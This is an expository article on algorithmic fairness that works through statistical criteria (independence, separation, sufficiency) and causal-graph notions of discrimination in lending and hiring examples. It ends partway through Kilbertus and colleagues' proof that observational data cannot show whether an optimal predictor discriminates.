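# Why observational data alone cannot show whether an optimal predictor discriminates

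## Background: optimal predictors, statistical fairness criteria and causal graphs

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies how automated predictions affect groups such as races and sexes, and how to tell whether a prediction discriminates. Many of its tests are statistical. An auditor gathers a predictor's outputs, the outcomes that followed and each person's group, then checks whether some rate, such as the share of reliable borrowers a bank turned down, is equal across the groups. These tests have a limit that more data cannot remove. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two imaginary situations that seem to call for different verdicts on fairness but produce identical statistics. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) describes the difference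 in causal terms and proves that no test computed from the statistics alone can in general detect it, even when the predictor is the most accurate one possible.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Its scores are as accurate as the application form allows, but members of one racial group score lower on average than members of another. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, found such a gap when they linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. In 2020, the average VantageScore 4.0, a common American credit score, was 719 for White individuals and 621 for Black individuals. To find out whether a score with such a gap discriminates, an auditor might examine every application, score and repayment on file, for any number of customers. Probability theory describes what these records contain,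 but researchers use causal graphs to describe how the recorded facts came about.

### What unlimited records contain

A is the protected attribute, the group characteristic on which someone might discriminate, and X denotes the features, which are everything else on the application. Y is the label, the outcome that the bank wants to predict, with Y = 1 if the applicant repays and Y = 0 if not. R is the predictor, the score that the bank computes. The joint distribution of these variables gives the probability of every combination of their values. If A, Y and R each take two values, their joint distribution consists of eight probabilities. A finite archive provides estimates of these probabilities, and the estimates improve as the archive grows. Even an unlimited archive would provide only their exact values.

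A bank's real records contain less information than the full joint distribution, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Assuming that the auditor knows the full joint distribution therefore makes a negative result stronger, since any question the auditor can't answer from that distribution can't be answered from real records either.

The Bayes-optimal predictor, R\*, is the one with the least expected error that its inputs permit. Hardt and colleagues define it through squared error, as the function r(X, A) that minimises E[(Y − r(X, A))²]. The solution is

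R\* = E[Y | X, A],

the average of Y among people who share the same features and the same group. For a yes-or-no label this average is simply the probability of repayment, P(Y = 1 | X, A). Any increasing function of R\* puts applicants in the same order and serves equally well for deciding whom to accept, so it counts as optimal too. Being optimal is a long way from being right every time. If half of the people with a certain file repay, the best score for all of them is 0.5, and it misses each one by half.

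In a small invented example, there are two groups of 1,000 people. The bank knows only each person's group and whether their credit file is clean or shows a missed payment.

| Group | Credit file | People | Repay | R\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | clean | 800 | 720 | 0.9 |
| A = 0 | missed payment | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | clean | 400 | 360 | 0.9 |
| A = 1 | missed payment | 600 | 300 | 0.5 |

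No predictor with these inputs can do better than R\*. Its average is 0.82 in group 0 and 0.66 in group 1, which are also the groups' base rates, the shares of their members who repay. In this population R\* does not depend on A, because people with the same file repay at the same rate in both groups. If only 40% of the people in group 1 with a missed payment had repaid, the optimal predictor would have used group membership directly, giving them a score of 0.4 and members of group 0 with identical files a score of 0.5.

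Removing attribute A from a model's inputs is often a weak remedy for discrimination. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of browsing histories. A visit to one website may correlate only slightly with being female, but a long history contains many such correlations, which together predict gender well. A model that would have used the attribute can then recover it from the remaining features and compute essentially the same function.

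### Three statistical criteria

An observational criterion is any test whose result depends only on the joint distribution of A, Y, X and R. Hardt and colleagues use a narrower class of tests, which they call oblivious. The result of an oblivious test depends only on A, Y and R, not on the features or the formula behind the score. They chose this class partly because many scores are proprietary and outsiders see only the resulting number. They also wanted to avoid interpreting individual features subjectively or making causal assumptions about them.

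Researchers have proposed dozens of such criteria, and most are variants of three or related to them. The symbol ⊥ denotes statistical independence, and each equation must hold for all groups a and b and all values r and y.

- **Independence**, R ⊥ A: P(R = r | A = a) = P(R = r | A = b).
- **Separation**, R ⊥ A | Y: P(R = r | Y = y, A = a) = P(R = r | Y = y, A = b).
- **Sufficiency**, Y ⊥ A | R: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b).

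Independence, which many papers call demographic parity, holds when scores have the same distribution in every group. For a bank that only accepts or refuses applicants, this means equal acceptance rates. A bank can satisfy independence and still treat one group badly, for example by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, while accepting both at the same rate. If the groups repay at different rates, a predictor that is always right violates independence.

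Separation, also known as equalized odds, holds when people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group. In lending, this must be true both for people who will repay and for people who will default. For accept-or-refuse decisions, separation means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A predictor that is always right satisfies separation. Sufficiency holds when people with the same score have the same chance of repaying in every group, so knowing the group doesn't help predict repayment once the score is known. Calibration by group is a slightly stronger property that also requires this chance to equal the score, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in any group repay.

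In the invented population, R\* fails independence, since 80% of group 0 but only 40% of group 1 score 0.9. It also fails separation. Among people who repay, 88% of group 0 (720 of 820) and 55% of group 1 (360 of 660) get the high score, and among people who default, the figures are 44% and 12%. But R\* satisfies sufficiency, because people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups.

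### What follows from optimality alone

None of this is an accident of the numbers. R\* always satisfies sufficiency, by a one-line argument that Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, attribute to the tower property of expectations, the rule that one may average in stages:

E[Y | R\*, A] = E[ E[Y | X, A] | R\*, A ] = E[R\* | R\*, A] = R\*.

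An optimal predictor gives each person a score equal to the average outcome of people with identical features, including group membership. Among members of a group who share a score, the average outcome therefore equals that score, regardless of the group.

The failure of separation takes a little more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, gave a proof that needs only averages. Let pₐ be the base rate in group a. Because R\* is calibrated, its average in the group equals pₐ. Let u be the average score of people who default and v the average score of people who repay. If separation held, u and v would be the same in both groups, so that

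pₐ = (1 − pₐ)·u + pₐ·v

for a = 0 and for a = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives p₀ − p₁ = (p₀ − p₁)(v − u). If the base rates differ, v − u must equal 1, and since scores lie between 0 and 1 this forces u = 0 and v = 1. Everyone who defaults scores 0 and everyone who repays scores 1, which is perfect prediction. Whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, then, R\* violates separation. In the table v is about 0.85 for group 0 and 0.72 for group 1.

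If the average of R\* in each group equals that group's base rate, R\* cannot satisfy independence when the base rates differ. For a yes-or-no label, a score can satisfy both independence and separation only if the base rates are equal or the score carries no information about Y. Under separation, each group's score distribution is a mixture of the repayers' and defaulters' distributions, with weights pₐ and 1 − pₐ. Groups with different weights therefore have different score distributions, unless repayers and defaulters have the same distribution. This conflict can disappear when Y has more than two possible values.

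What do these results reveal about discrimination? Very little, I think one has to conclude from the premises.

The derivations assume an optimal predictor and unequal base rates, but nothing about why the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem makes no assumption about the process that produced the labels, features and groups. The invented table would look the same whether members of group 1 missed payments because employers underpaid them or because they were younger on average. An auditor who finds that an optimal score satisfies sufficiency but not separation has learned that the groups repay at different rates and that the bank cannot predict every default, both of which the records already showed.

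Real scores are only approximately optimal. Liu and colleagues showed that a score's average departure from sufficiency is at most four times the square root of its excess squared error over R\*. An excess of 0.0001 therefore limits the departure to at most 0.04. As the excess shrinks, the violations of separation and independence approach levels that depend on the difference in base rates and, for separation, also on how noisy the prediction task is. Training without regard to fairness therefore tends to satisfy sufficiency and violate the other two criteria. However, R\* has access to A. If the bank may not use A, and the features do not make up for its absence, the excess error can stay large and sufficiency can fail.

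American lending data contain such failures. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from an online platform whose model excludes race and gender. The study compared returns by race and gender, which the platform had inferred from borrowers' names and places of residence. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3% against 9.1% for women. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same features. They traced the gaps partly to miscalibration, as the estimated risk was too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. Adding race and gender to the model would correct these errors but break fair-lending law.

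Bakker and colleagues found a similar pattern in credit scores, which also aren't allowed to use race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black individuals and 47% of White individuals fell seriously behind on a debt in the following four years. By the standard of sufficiency, the score overstates how likely Black borrowers are to repay, relative to White borrowers. But Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports from the same project that among 25-year-olds with spotless repayment records both before and after the score, Black consumers scored on average more than 30 points lower than White consumers. The same records can therefore support a complaint of bias against either group, and whenever delinquency rates differ, it is mathematically certain that some complaint of this sort can be made.

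### What the criteria are good for

A lender who dislikes the violation of separation can remove it by accepting less accurate predictions. The optimal equal-odds predictor, R̃, is the most accurate predictor that satisfies separation. Hardt and colleagues proved that it can be built from R\* and A alone, without going back to the features. This works because the features carry no further information about Y once R\* is known. Replacing a person's features with those of a random member of the same group with the same R\* therefore changes neither the expected error nor the joint distribution of A, Y and the resulting prediction. In practice the builder sets a different threshold for each group, and sometimes decides at random for applicants who fall between two thresholds, until the error rates match. This method cannot improve predictions for the worst-predicted group, so it makes predictions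 for the other groups equally inaccurate.

One test of these criteria used a 2003 sample of 301,536 American credit scores, with race as the protected attribute A. For a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, a single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equalized odds kept 80.2%, and equal acceptance rates kept 69.8%. A milder condition called equal opportunity, which equalizes acceptance rates only among people who would not default, kept 92.8%.

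Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, question whether such conditions should be imposed. They argue that we should expect accurate scores to produce unequal error rates when risk is distributed differently across groups, and that equalising the rates often means misclassifying people whose risk was estimated correctly. They also criticise calibration as a test of fairness. A bank that wants to keep out minority applicants can score everyone by neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If majority and minority residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. I think this example is the stronger objection to certifying fairness with such criteria, because the score passes the test by discarding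 information.

Hardt and colleagues advise readers to treat their criterion as a way of measuring possible unfairness. They conclude that neither satisfying nor violating it proves whether a predictor is fair, and that experts in the relevant field should investigate suspicious results.

There is a good case for observational criteria. *Causal Humility* (2026) notes that they make disparities measurable without a full account of how the disparities arise, but adds that this also limits the claims they can support. Error rates by group show which groups a predictor's mistakes affect most, and publishing them gives the predictor's owner a reason to collect better data on the people it serves badly. Observational criteria are also useful in American law. Under disparate-impact doctrine, as Coots and colleagues describe it, a plaintiff who identifies a practice that produces a statistically significant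 disparity shifts the burden to the lender, who must then show that the practice is necessary to a legitimate aim, in effect the assessment of creditworthiness. A disparity is therefore enough to start the inquiry, but settling it requires an explanation of why the disparity exists.

### Structural equations, causal graphs and interventions

Such an account concerns mechanisms, and a structural equation model is a standard way to write them down. In the form that Kilbertus and colleagues use, every variable V has an equation V = f(parents of V, N). The parents are the variables that directly influence V, and N is a noise term that represents all other influences and is independent of the other noise terms. The equations can be read as instructions for drawing the noise and then computing the variables, causes before effects. Repeating this produces a population, so the model determines a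 joint distribution.

The causal graph of the model has one node for each variable and an arrow from each parent to its child, with no cycles. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, along which one variable can influence another. If race (A) affects wealth and wealth affects the credit score (R), the graph contains the directed path A → wealth → R. Wealth is then a mediator, a variable through which one variable influences another. The predictor is also a node, with arrows from its inputs and no arrows out. Removing A from the inputs deletes the arrow A → R but not the path through wealth.

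Two variables can also be correlated when neither influences the other. They may share a common cause, which is called hidden if nobody recorded it. Or the analyst may have selected on a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Suppose a bank approves all applicants who have a high income or a guarantor and rejects the rest, and suppose the two are unrelated among applicants. Among approved borrowers they are negatively correlated, since anyone approved without a high income must have a guarantor. An archive of only approved loans contains this correlation, though no mechanism connects income with having a guarantor.

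An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. This differs from observing that X = x. To compute the intervention's effect, we replace the equation for X with X = x, which removes every arrow into X from the graph. We then run the remaining equations as before.

In this example, observing a variable and intervening on it give different results. Let H = 1 if a person has a steady job, X = 1 if they have a savings account, and Y = 1 if they repay a loan. Each noise term is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

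- H = 1 if N_H < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X = 1 if N_X < 0.2 + 0.6·H, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if N_Y < 0.5 + 0.4·H, otherwise 0

Half the population has a steady job. Of those who do, 80% have a savings account and 90% repay; of those who do not, 20% have an account and 50% repay. By the last equation, the account itself has no effect on repayment. But 80% of account holders have steady jobs, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, while the same calculation for people without an account gives 0.58. Asking about savings accounts therefore helps a bank predict repayment. If the bank opened an account for everybody, however, half the population would still have steady jobs, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Closing every account would also give 0.70, so intervening on accounts makes no difference to repayment, despite the observed difference of 24 percentage points.

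Now suppose nobody recorded H. The records then give only the joint distribution of X and Y: 41% of people have an account and repay, 9% have an account and default, 29% repay without an account and 21% default without one. A different model produces exactly these figures. It has no H, half the population has an account, and having an account directly raises the chance of repayment from 0.58 to 0.82, so opening an account for everybody would raise the repayment rate to 82%. No observations of X and Y could distinguish the two models, but their predictions about what would happen if the bank intervened are different. A model with the arrow from Y to X can also match the figures. We can reject that model because we know people open the account before they repay the loan, but the four percentages don't include the order of events.

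Recording H would tell the first two models apart, since account holders and others with the same job status repay at the same rate. Recording more variables does not always help in this way. Kilbertus and colleagues note that several structural equation models with different graphs can usually produce the same joint distribution, and their theorem applies this to R\* and R̃. The theorem concerns what they call unresolved discrimination, roughly an influence of A on the predictor that does not pass through any variable people accept as a justification.

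## Unresolved discrimination and the notions close to it

Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, uses language requirements to show that the influence of a protected attribute is not always objectionable. The law may forbid employers to discriminate by country of origin, which often affects language skill. Yet an employer hiring someone to answer customers' letters may reasonably require applicants to write the local language well. Kilbertus and his co-authors turned this distinction between objectionable and acceptable influence into a definition by labelling the variables of a causal graph.

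In the hiring example, A = 1 for applicants born abroad and A = 0 for everyone else. L is the result of a language test, X is a rating from previous employers, and R is the hiring score. Country of origin influences L. It also influences X, both because people who speak the language better earn better ratings and because some employers mark down foreign-born staff regardless of their skill. The graph therefore has the arrows A → L, L → X and A → X, as well as an arrow into R from each input the employer uses.

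### The definition

A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way people have judged acceptable. Here it is L. In Definition 1 of Kilbertus and colleagues, a variable V exhibits unresolved discrimination if two conditions hold:

1. V is not itself a resolving variable.
2. There is a directed path from A to V that no resolving variable blocks.

A variable blocks a path if it lies on the path strictly between the two ends.

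Suppose the score R uses both the language test L and the ratings X. Three directed paths then lead from A to R: A → L → R, A → L → X → R and A → X → R. L blocks the first two, but nothing blocks the third, so R exhibits unresolved discrimination. X does too, through the arrow A → X. L does not, but only because of condition 1, since no variable lies between A and L to block the path. If the employer drops the ratings, only A → L → R remains, and R no longer exhibits unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues propose this standard remedy of first checking the features for unresolved discrimination and then giving the predictor only those without it.

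A path counts as resolved if it contains one resolving variable, whatever happened earlier on it. If local schools taught immigrant children badly and their language skills suffered, the path from origin through schooling and language to the score still counts as resolved. Anyone who labels language (L) as resolving therefore also accepts the score differences that bad schooling caused through language.

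The result also depends on how detailed the graph is. The arrow A → X represents every influence of origin on ratings that bypasses the listed variables. If all of that influence ran through familiarity with local software, and people accepted that familiarity as a resolving variable, adding it to the graph would remove the unresolved discrimination without changing anyone's score.

### The skeptic and the benevolent viewpoint

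Definition 1 reflects what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, under which every directed path from A to R is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a variable that someone has named a proxy. A proxy, such as an applicant's surname S, is a descendant of A that should not affect the prediction and is usually easy to observe and strongly correlated with A. A variable exhibits potential proxy discrimination if it is not itself a proxy and some directed path from A reaches it through a proxy.

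The two viewpoints differ on unlabelled variables. If the auditor has labelled L as resolving and S as a proxy but has not labelled X, the path A → X → R is a fault from the skeptic viewpoint and acceptable from the benevolent one. In effect, a skeptic expects the employer to justify each influence of origin, while a benevolent auditor expects critics to name the one they object to.

A path can also have both labels. If language teachers neglect pupils with foreign surnames, the graph contains the path A → S → L → R. L resolves this path, but the path also runs through the proxy S. An auditor who wants to use both definitions must decide which label takes precedence.

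### Causal analogues of independence and separation

If no variable is resolving, a predictor avoids unresolved discrimination only when no directed path leads from A to the predictor. Kilbertus and colleagues call this a causal analogue of independence. In the thesis, Kilbertus conjectures that most people also understand demographic parity this way, as the requirement that group membership should not affect the prediction. But a predictor can satisfy either the causal or the statistical version without satisfying the other.

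Suppose a company posts its engineers abroad, so that their children are more often born there, and engineers teach their children more mathematics than other parents. A hiring score that uses only a mathematics test then correlates with country of birth and violates independence. But being born abroad does not influence the test result, so no directed path runs from country of birth to the score.

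*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the opposite case with a hypothetical college. Its two departments admit applicants based on their hobbies, which depend on gender. One department admits 80% of male and 20% of female applicants, and the other does the reverse. Four fifths of each gender apply to the department with the lower admission rate for that gender, so the college admits 32% of men and 32% of women. Independence holds exactly, although gender influences admission through hobbies.

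If the label Y is the only resolving variable, A may influence R only through Y. This is the causal analogue of separation, and again neither implies the other. For example, ratings from previous employers might perfectly determine who passes the probation period, so that R = X = Y. Separation then holds, because the score cannot vary among people with the same Y. But the path A → X → R bypasses Y.

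Suppose instead that half of each group is skilled, that R records skill, and that supervisors pass every local recruit but only the skilled foreign-born ones. Among those who pass, half of the locals and all of the foreign-born have R = 1. Origin has no influence on the score, but separation fails because Y is a collider, with arrows from both skill and origin.

The analogy with separation also depends on timing. A directed path can pass through Y to R only if Y influences one of the predictor's inputs, as a disease influences symptoms. Repayment of a future loan cannot influence today's score, so in such forecasts no path can pass through Y, and the causal analogues of separation and independence become the same requirement. The statistical criteria still differ, since a perfect forecast satisfies separation but violates independence whenever outcome rates differ between groups.

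### Four neighbouring notions

Several other causal definitions use the same graphs but ask for something else. To compare them, let the hiring example have simple equations, with noise terms that average zero:

L = 70 − 20·A + N_L

X = L − 10·A + N_X

Foreign-born applicants score 20 points lower on the language test on average, and previous employers deduct a further 10 points from their ratings. N_X might represent diligence, which a language test doesn't measure.

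**Proxy discrimination.** A predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination with respect to the surname S if, for all values s and s′,

P(R | do(S = s)) = P(R | do(S = s′)).

One test is whether changing the surname, the proxy here, on every file would leave the distribution of scores the same. The score R = X passes this test as long as surnames have no effect on ratings, but it exhibits unresolved discrimination because of the arrow A → X. Kilbertus and colleagues call the path-based version "potential" because a predictor can take the proxy as an input and use it to cancel the proxy's influence on other features. Paths through the proxy then exist, but intervening on the surname does not change the distribution of scores.

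**Counterfactual fairness.** Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a person's prediction would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another group:

P(R_{A←a}(U) = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R_{A←a′}(U) = r | X = x, A = a).

Here X stands for all recorded features, including L, and U for the unrecorded background factors. To calculate a counterfactual, we infer U from the person's data, replace A by a′ in the equations, and recompute everything downstream of A. Suppose the score is R = L. A foreign-born applicant with 50 points would have had 70 if born locally, so the score is counterfactually unfair, though it exhibits no unresolved discrimination. The criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* therefore corresponds to the case without resolving variables. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) combines the two ideas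 by using an extra intervention, do(L = l), to hold the resolving variables fixed while A changes.

**Path-specific effects.** Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along disallowed paths. For a score computed from L and X, the effect along A → X → R is

E[R(L(0), X(1, L(0)))] − E[R(L(0), X(0, L(0)))].

L(0) is the language skill a person would have if born locally. X(1, L(0)) is the rating that person would get if previous employers treated them as foreign-born but their language skill stayed at L(0). For R = X, the effect is −10.

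Path-specific fairness depends on which paths an auditor accepts, whereas Definition 1 depends on which variables the auditor accepts. Suppose interviewers record an impression J of each applicant and favour people who speak as they do. An auditor might accept A → L → R and reject A → L → J → R. Under Definition 1 both paths count as resolved because L lies on both, but a path-specific rule can forbid the path through J and allow the other. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that judging every path would be more comprehensive, but consider it tedious in practice. As defined in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), path-specific fairness is the same as counterfactual fairness when the auditor counts all the paths and conditions on all the features.

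**Interventional fairness.** Salimi and colleagues begin with a set K of recorded variables other than A and R. A predictor is K-fair if, for every r and k,

P(R = r | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(R = r | do(A = 1), do(K = k)).

A predictor is interventionally fair if, for every set K of other variables held fixed by intervention, the distribution of its predictions is the same whatever value the protected attribute is set to. It is justifiably fair if this holds for every K that contains all the admissible variables, which play the same role as resolving ones. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses "interventional fairness" more loosely, to mean equality when exactly the admissible variables are fixed.

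Intervening and observing can again give different answers. In a second imaginary college from Salimi and colleagues, both departments admit on qualifications alone and half of each gender is qualified. One department admits 80% of its female applicants and 100% of its male applicants, while the other admits 20% of its female applicants and 44.4% of its male applicants, because qualified men and women choose departments differently. Comparing admission rates within departments suggests bias against women, but if somebody assigned the applicants to departments, each department would admit half of the women and half of the men.

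Justifiable fairness is the notion closest to Definition 1. Salimi and colleagues proved that a predictor is justifiably fair if every directed path from A to R contains an admissible variable, and that the converse holds under faithfulness. Without faithfulness, the converse can fail. Suppose an admissions office tosses a coin for each applicant, admits only men on heads and only women on tails, and doesn't record the result. Half of each gender gets in, and there is no recorded variable to fix, so the procedure is interventionally fair. Yet gender influences every decision, and the arrow from gender to admission is unresolved discrimination. If the office recorded the tosses, fixing the coin's value would show that admission depends on gender.

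The notions also differ on ordinary linear scores. The table compares four scores in the hiring example, with L as the resolving variable. The third column shows how much a local applicant's score would change if that person had been born abroad, and the fourth shows the part of this change that bypasses L.

| Score | Unresolved discrimination | Total change | Change bypassing L | Equal under do(A), do(L) |
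|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = L | no | −20 | 0 | yes |
| R = X | yes | −30 | −10 | no |
| R = X + 10·A | yes | −20 | 0 | yes |
| R = X + 30·A | yes | 0 | +20 | no |

Only the last score is counterfactually fair, because it gives foreign-born applicants 20 points more than equally diligent locals with the same language skill. In this model, a linear score can satisfy both counterfactual fairness and equality given L only if it ignores language skill. An auditor who asks for "causal fairness" without saying which kind has therefore not decided whether the language requirement is legitimate.

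### Paths whose effects cancel

The score R = X + 10·A shows a difficulty with defining discrimination by the existence of paths. The direct arrow from A adds 10 points and the path through ratings subtracts 10, so every applicant's score is L + N_X, language skill plus diligence. The score still exhibits unresolved discrimination under Definition 1, because nothing blocks either path.

Kilbertus and colleagues construct this kind of score in their procedure for avoiding unresolved discrimination. They fix the resolving variable at random draws from its usual distribution and then require that interventions on A leave the distribution of R unchanged. With linear equations and access to A, this requirement yields the weight of +10. Read literally, their definition of unresolved discrimination still applies to the score this procedure produces. They allowed for cancellation in proxy discrimination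 by separating potential from actual discrimination, but made no such distinction for unresolved discrimination.

Kusner and colleagues give an example in which cancellation is plainly desirable. An insurer wants to predict accidents, Y = γU, where U is aggressive driving that nobody records. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. The preference for red is X = αA + βU. A linear regression of Y on X alone charges that group more. A regression on both X and A gives

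R = (γ/β)(X − αA) = γU,

which doesn't depend on race at all. The fair predictor has two directed paths from A and the unfair one has only one. If the insurer could measure U directly, it would charge everyone the same premiums as under the fair predictor, and the graph would have no path from A to R. Whether a path exists therefore depends on how the insurer computes the premiums as well as on what people pay.

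Paths that cancel still matter. The balance in the hiring score holds only while previous employers deduct exactly 10 points. If they began to deduct 15, foreign-born applicants would lose 5 points under R = X + 10·A, but R = L would not change. In the coin example, the effects cancel only on average, and every rejected applicant would have been admitted had they been of the other gender. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) treat the mechanisms as the ground truth about discrimination and distinguish them from the measures analysts compute. An unblocked path is sound evidence that such a mechanism exists, but an auditor needs a further calculation to learn whether it harms anyone. Kilbertus and colleagues say only that unresolved discrimination in a predictor "is worrisome and demands further scrutiny".

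### Features with mixed influences

Origin influences the ratings X in an acceptable way, through language, and in an unacceptable way, through prejudice. Definition 1 has no category for a variable that carries both kinds of influence. X exhibits unresolved discrimination whether employers deduct 10 points or a hundredth of a point, and the standard remedy is to discard X. The employer then loses the information X contains about diligence.

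With access to A, the employer could avoid this loss by adding the 10 points back. Kilbertus and colleagues found no general way to remove the unresolved part of a feature without A while keeping the rest. In the linear example, the only safe weight on X without A is zero. A rule that bars an employer from using country of origin can therefore force a choice between a prejudiced input and a less accurate score. Choosing sensibly requires knowing the size of the disallowed effect, which one can get from a path-specific calculation but not from a yes-or-no definition.

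### Correlation through a cause of A

Criteria based on directed paths from A also miss some inputs that look like obvious proxies. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) considers a bank that must not use an applicant's religion. The religion of the applicant's parents predicts it well, but the arrow runs from the parents' religion to the applicant's. No directed path therefore leads from A to a score that uses the parents' religion, so the score exhibits no unresolved discrimination under Definition 1. It exhibits no potential proxy discrimination either, since a proxy must be a descendant of A.

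Their solution is to treat every ancestor of a protected attribute as protected too. Kusner and colleagues likewise say that if race is protected, the mother's race should be as well. This works for religion and race, but it covers too much in the case of the engineers' children. Their parents' occupation is a cause of their country of birth, so occupation would become a protected attribute, and the mathematics test would exhibit unresolved discrimination unless somebody declared it resolving. The graph has the same shape in both cases, with one cause of A influencing the score. The cases differ in why society protects the attribute and whether that reason extends to its causes.

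A related problem arises when the auditor examines the wrong causal graph. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank whose software learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion influences which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's model treats the holidays as an input with no arrow from religion, so changing the recorded religion would not change them. An auditor who traced paths only through the software would find no path from religion through the holidays.

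To catch such inputs, Chockler and Halpern propose that a regulator check whether the disallowed inputs reveal anything about the protected attributes, both on their own and beyond what the allowed inputs reveal. Checking the inputs separately is not enough. For example, if equal numbers of men and women own pets, but pet ownership is correlated with salary only among men, then pet ownership reveals something about gender only when combined with salary. However, this check is itself an observational criterion, and the mathematics test in the example of the engineers' children would fail it.

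## The theorem and its proof

Kilbertus and colleagues proved their theorem with two imaginary situations that Hardt and colleagues had described a year earlier. In each, a lender or an insurer has the same columns of data and computes the most accurate score it can from them.

### Wealth in one world, a record in the other

In World I, race affects wealth, and wealth alone determines how likely somebody is to repay a loan. The most accurate score is therefore wealth. This score violates separation, because racial groups differ in wealth even among people who repay. But Hardt and colleagues saw nothing directly discriminatory in scoring people by their wealth.

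In World II, one group contains more good risks than the other, and lenders see a record that reflects how good a risk each person is. The record might be a driving record for an insurer, past financial activity for a lender, or a criminal history for a court. Among equally good risks, the record is independent of race, so a score that uses only the record satisfies separation and seems fair, but it is not the most accurate score. In a group where most people are good risks, a middling record is probably bad luck, while in the other group it is more likely to indicate a bad risk. The best score therefore adds points for belonging to the group with more good risks. A lender who does not know an applicant's race could use a close substitute, such as the languages spoken at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession. Hardt and colleagues thought this score was, in a sense, profiling people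 by group.

The two appraisals are reversed for the optimal equal-odds predictor R̃. In World II, R̃ is the record alone, so people with the same record get the same score. In World I, R̃ is wealth corrected for race, so two equally wealthy applicants of different races get different scores. Hardt and colleagues called this "corrective discrimination" and compared it to affirmative action. They considered it reasonable because it moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the lender, who then has a reason to collect better data.

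### The statement of the theorem

Suppose we know the joint distribution of A, Y and the features X1, …, Xn, and have already decided which variables are resolving. Theorem 1 of Kilbertus and colleagues shows that even then, no observational criterion can determine in general whether R\* exhibits unresolved discrimination, that is, whether a directed path leads from A to R\* without passing through a resolving variable. The same is true of R̃.

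The word "generally" means that, although the answer may be easy to find for some joint distributions, no single observational criterion gives the right answer every time. One pair of causal models is enough to prove this. If both models generate the same joint distribution but the predictor discriminates in only one of them, any observational criterion returns the same result for both and is wrong about one. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) emphasises that the problem remains even when the auditor knows the resolving variables in advance. The auditor still needs the causal graph, and agreeing on which variables are resolving does not supply it.

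A proof of this kind must construct two models, show that they generate the same records, and show that the verdicts differ. Kilbertus and his co-authors correctly constructed the models and showed that they generate the same records, but their argument about the verdicts has a gap.

### Two recipes for the same records

To keep the formulas short, let A and Y take the values −1 and 1, with Y = 1 for people who repay. The logistic function

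σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) = 0.5, σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12. N(m, 1) denotes the normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and variance 1.

**World I** has the chain A → X1 → Y.

1. Let A be 1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Draw X1 from N(A + 1, 1) with probability σ(2A), and otherwise from N(A − 1, 1).
3. Let Y = 1 with probability σ(2·X1), and otherwise Y = −1.
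4. Set X2 = X1 − A.

**World II** has the chain A → Y → X2.

1. Let A be 1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Let Y = 1 with probability σ(2A), and otherwise Y = −1.
3. Draw X2 from N(Y, 1).
4. Set X1 = A + X2.

X1 is wealth in World I, measured on a scale where zero gives an even chance of repaying. In group 1, wealth follows a bell curve centred on 2 for 88% of people and one centred on 0 for the other 12%. In group −1, it follows a bell curve centred on −2 for 88% of people and one centred on 0 for the other 12%. X2 is wealth after a correction that subtracts one point for everyone in group 1 and adds one point for everyone in group −1.

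In World II, X2 is the record, which averages 1 among people with Y = 1 and −1 among the rest. X1 is the record plus one point for members of group 1 and minus one point for members of group −1.

The chain in World II makes sense only if Y is a lasting trait that affects the record, such as being a reliable payer or a careful driver, rather than a future event such as repaying a loan. Hardt and colleagues did not need this restriction because their argument concerned statistical dependence. They noted that undirected graphs would also fit their two scenarios.

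### The optimal score in each world

World I is the easy case. The recipe draws Y using X1 alone, so someone who knows X1 learns nothing more about Y from A or X2:

P(Y = 1 | A, X1, X2) = σ(2·X1).

This probability increases with X1. Any increasing function of the true probability counts as optimal, so R\* = X1.

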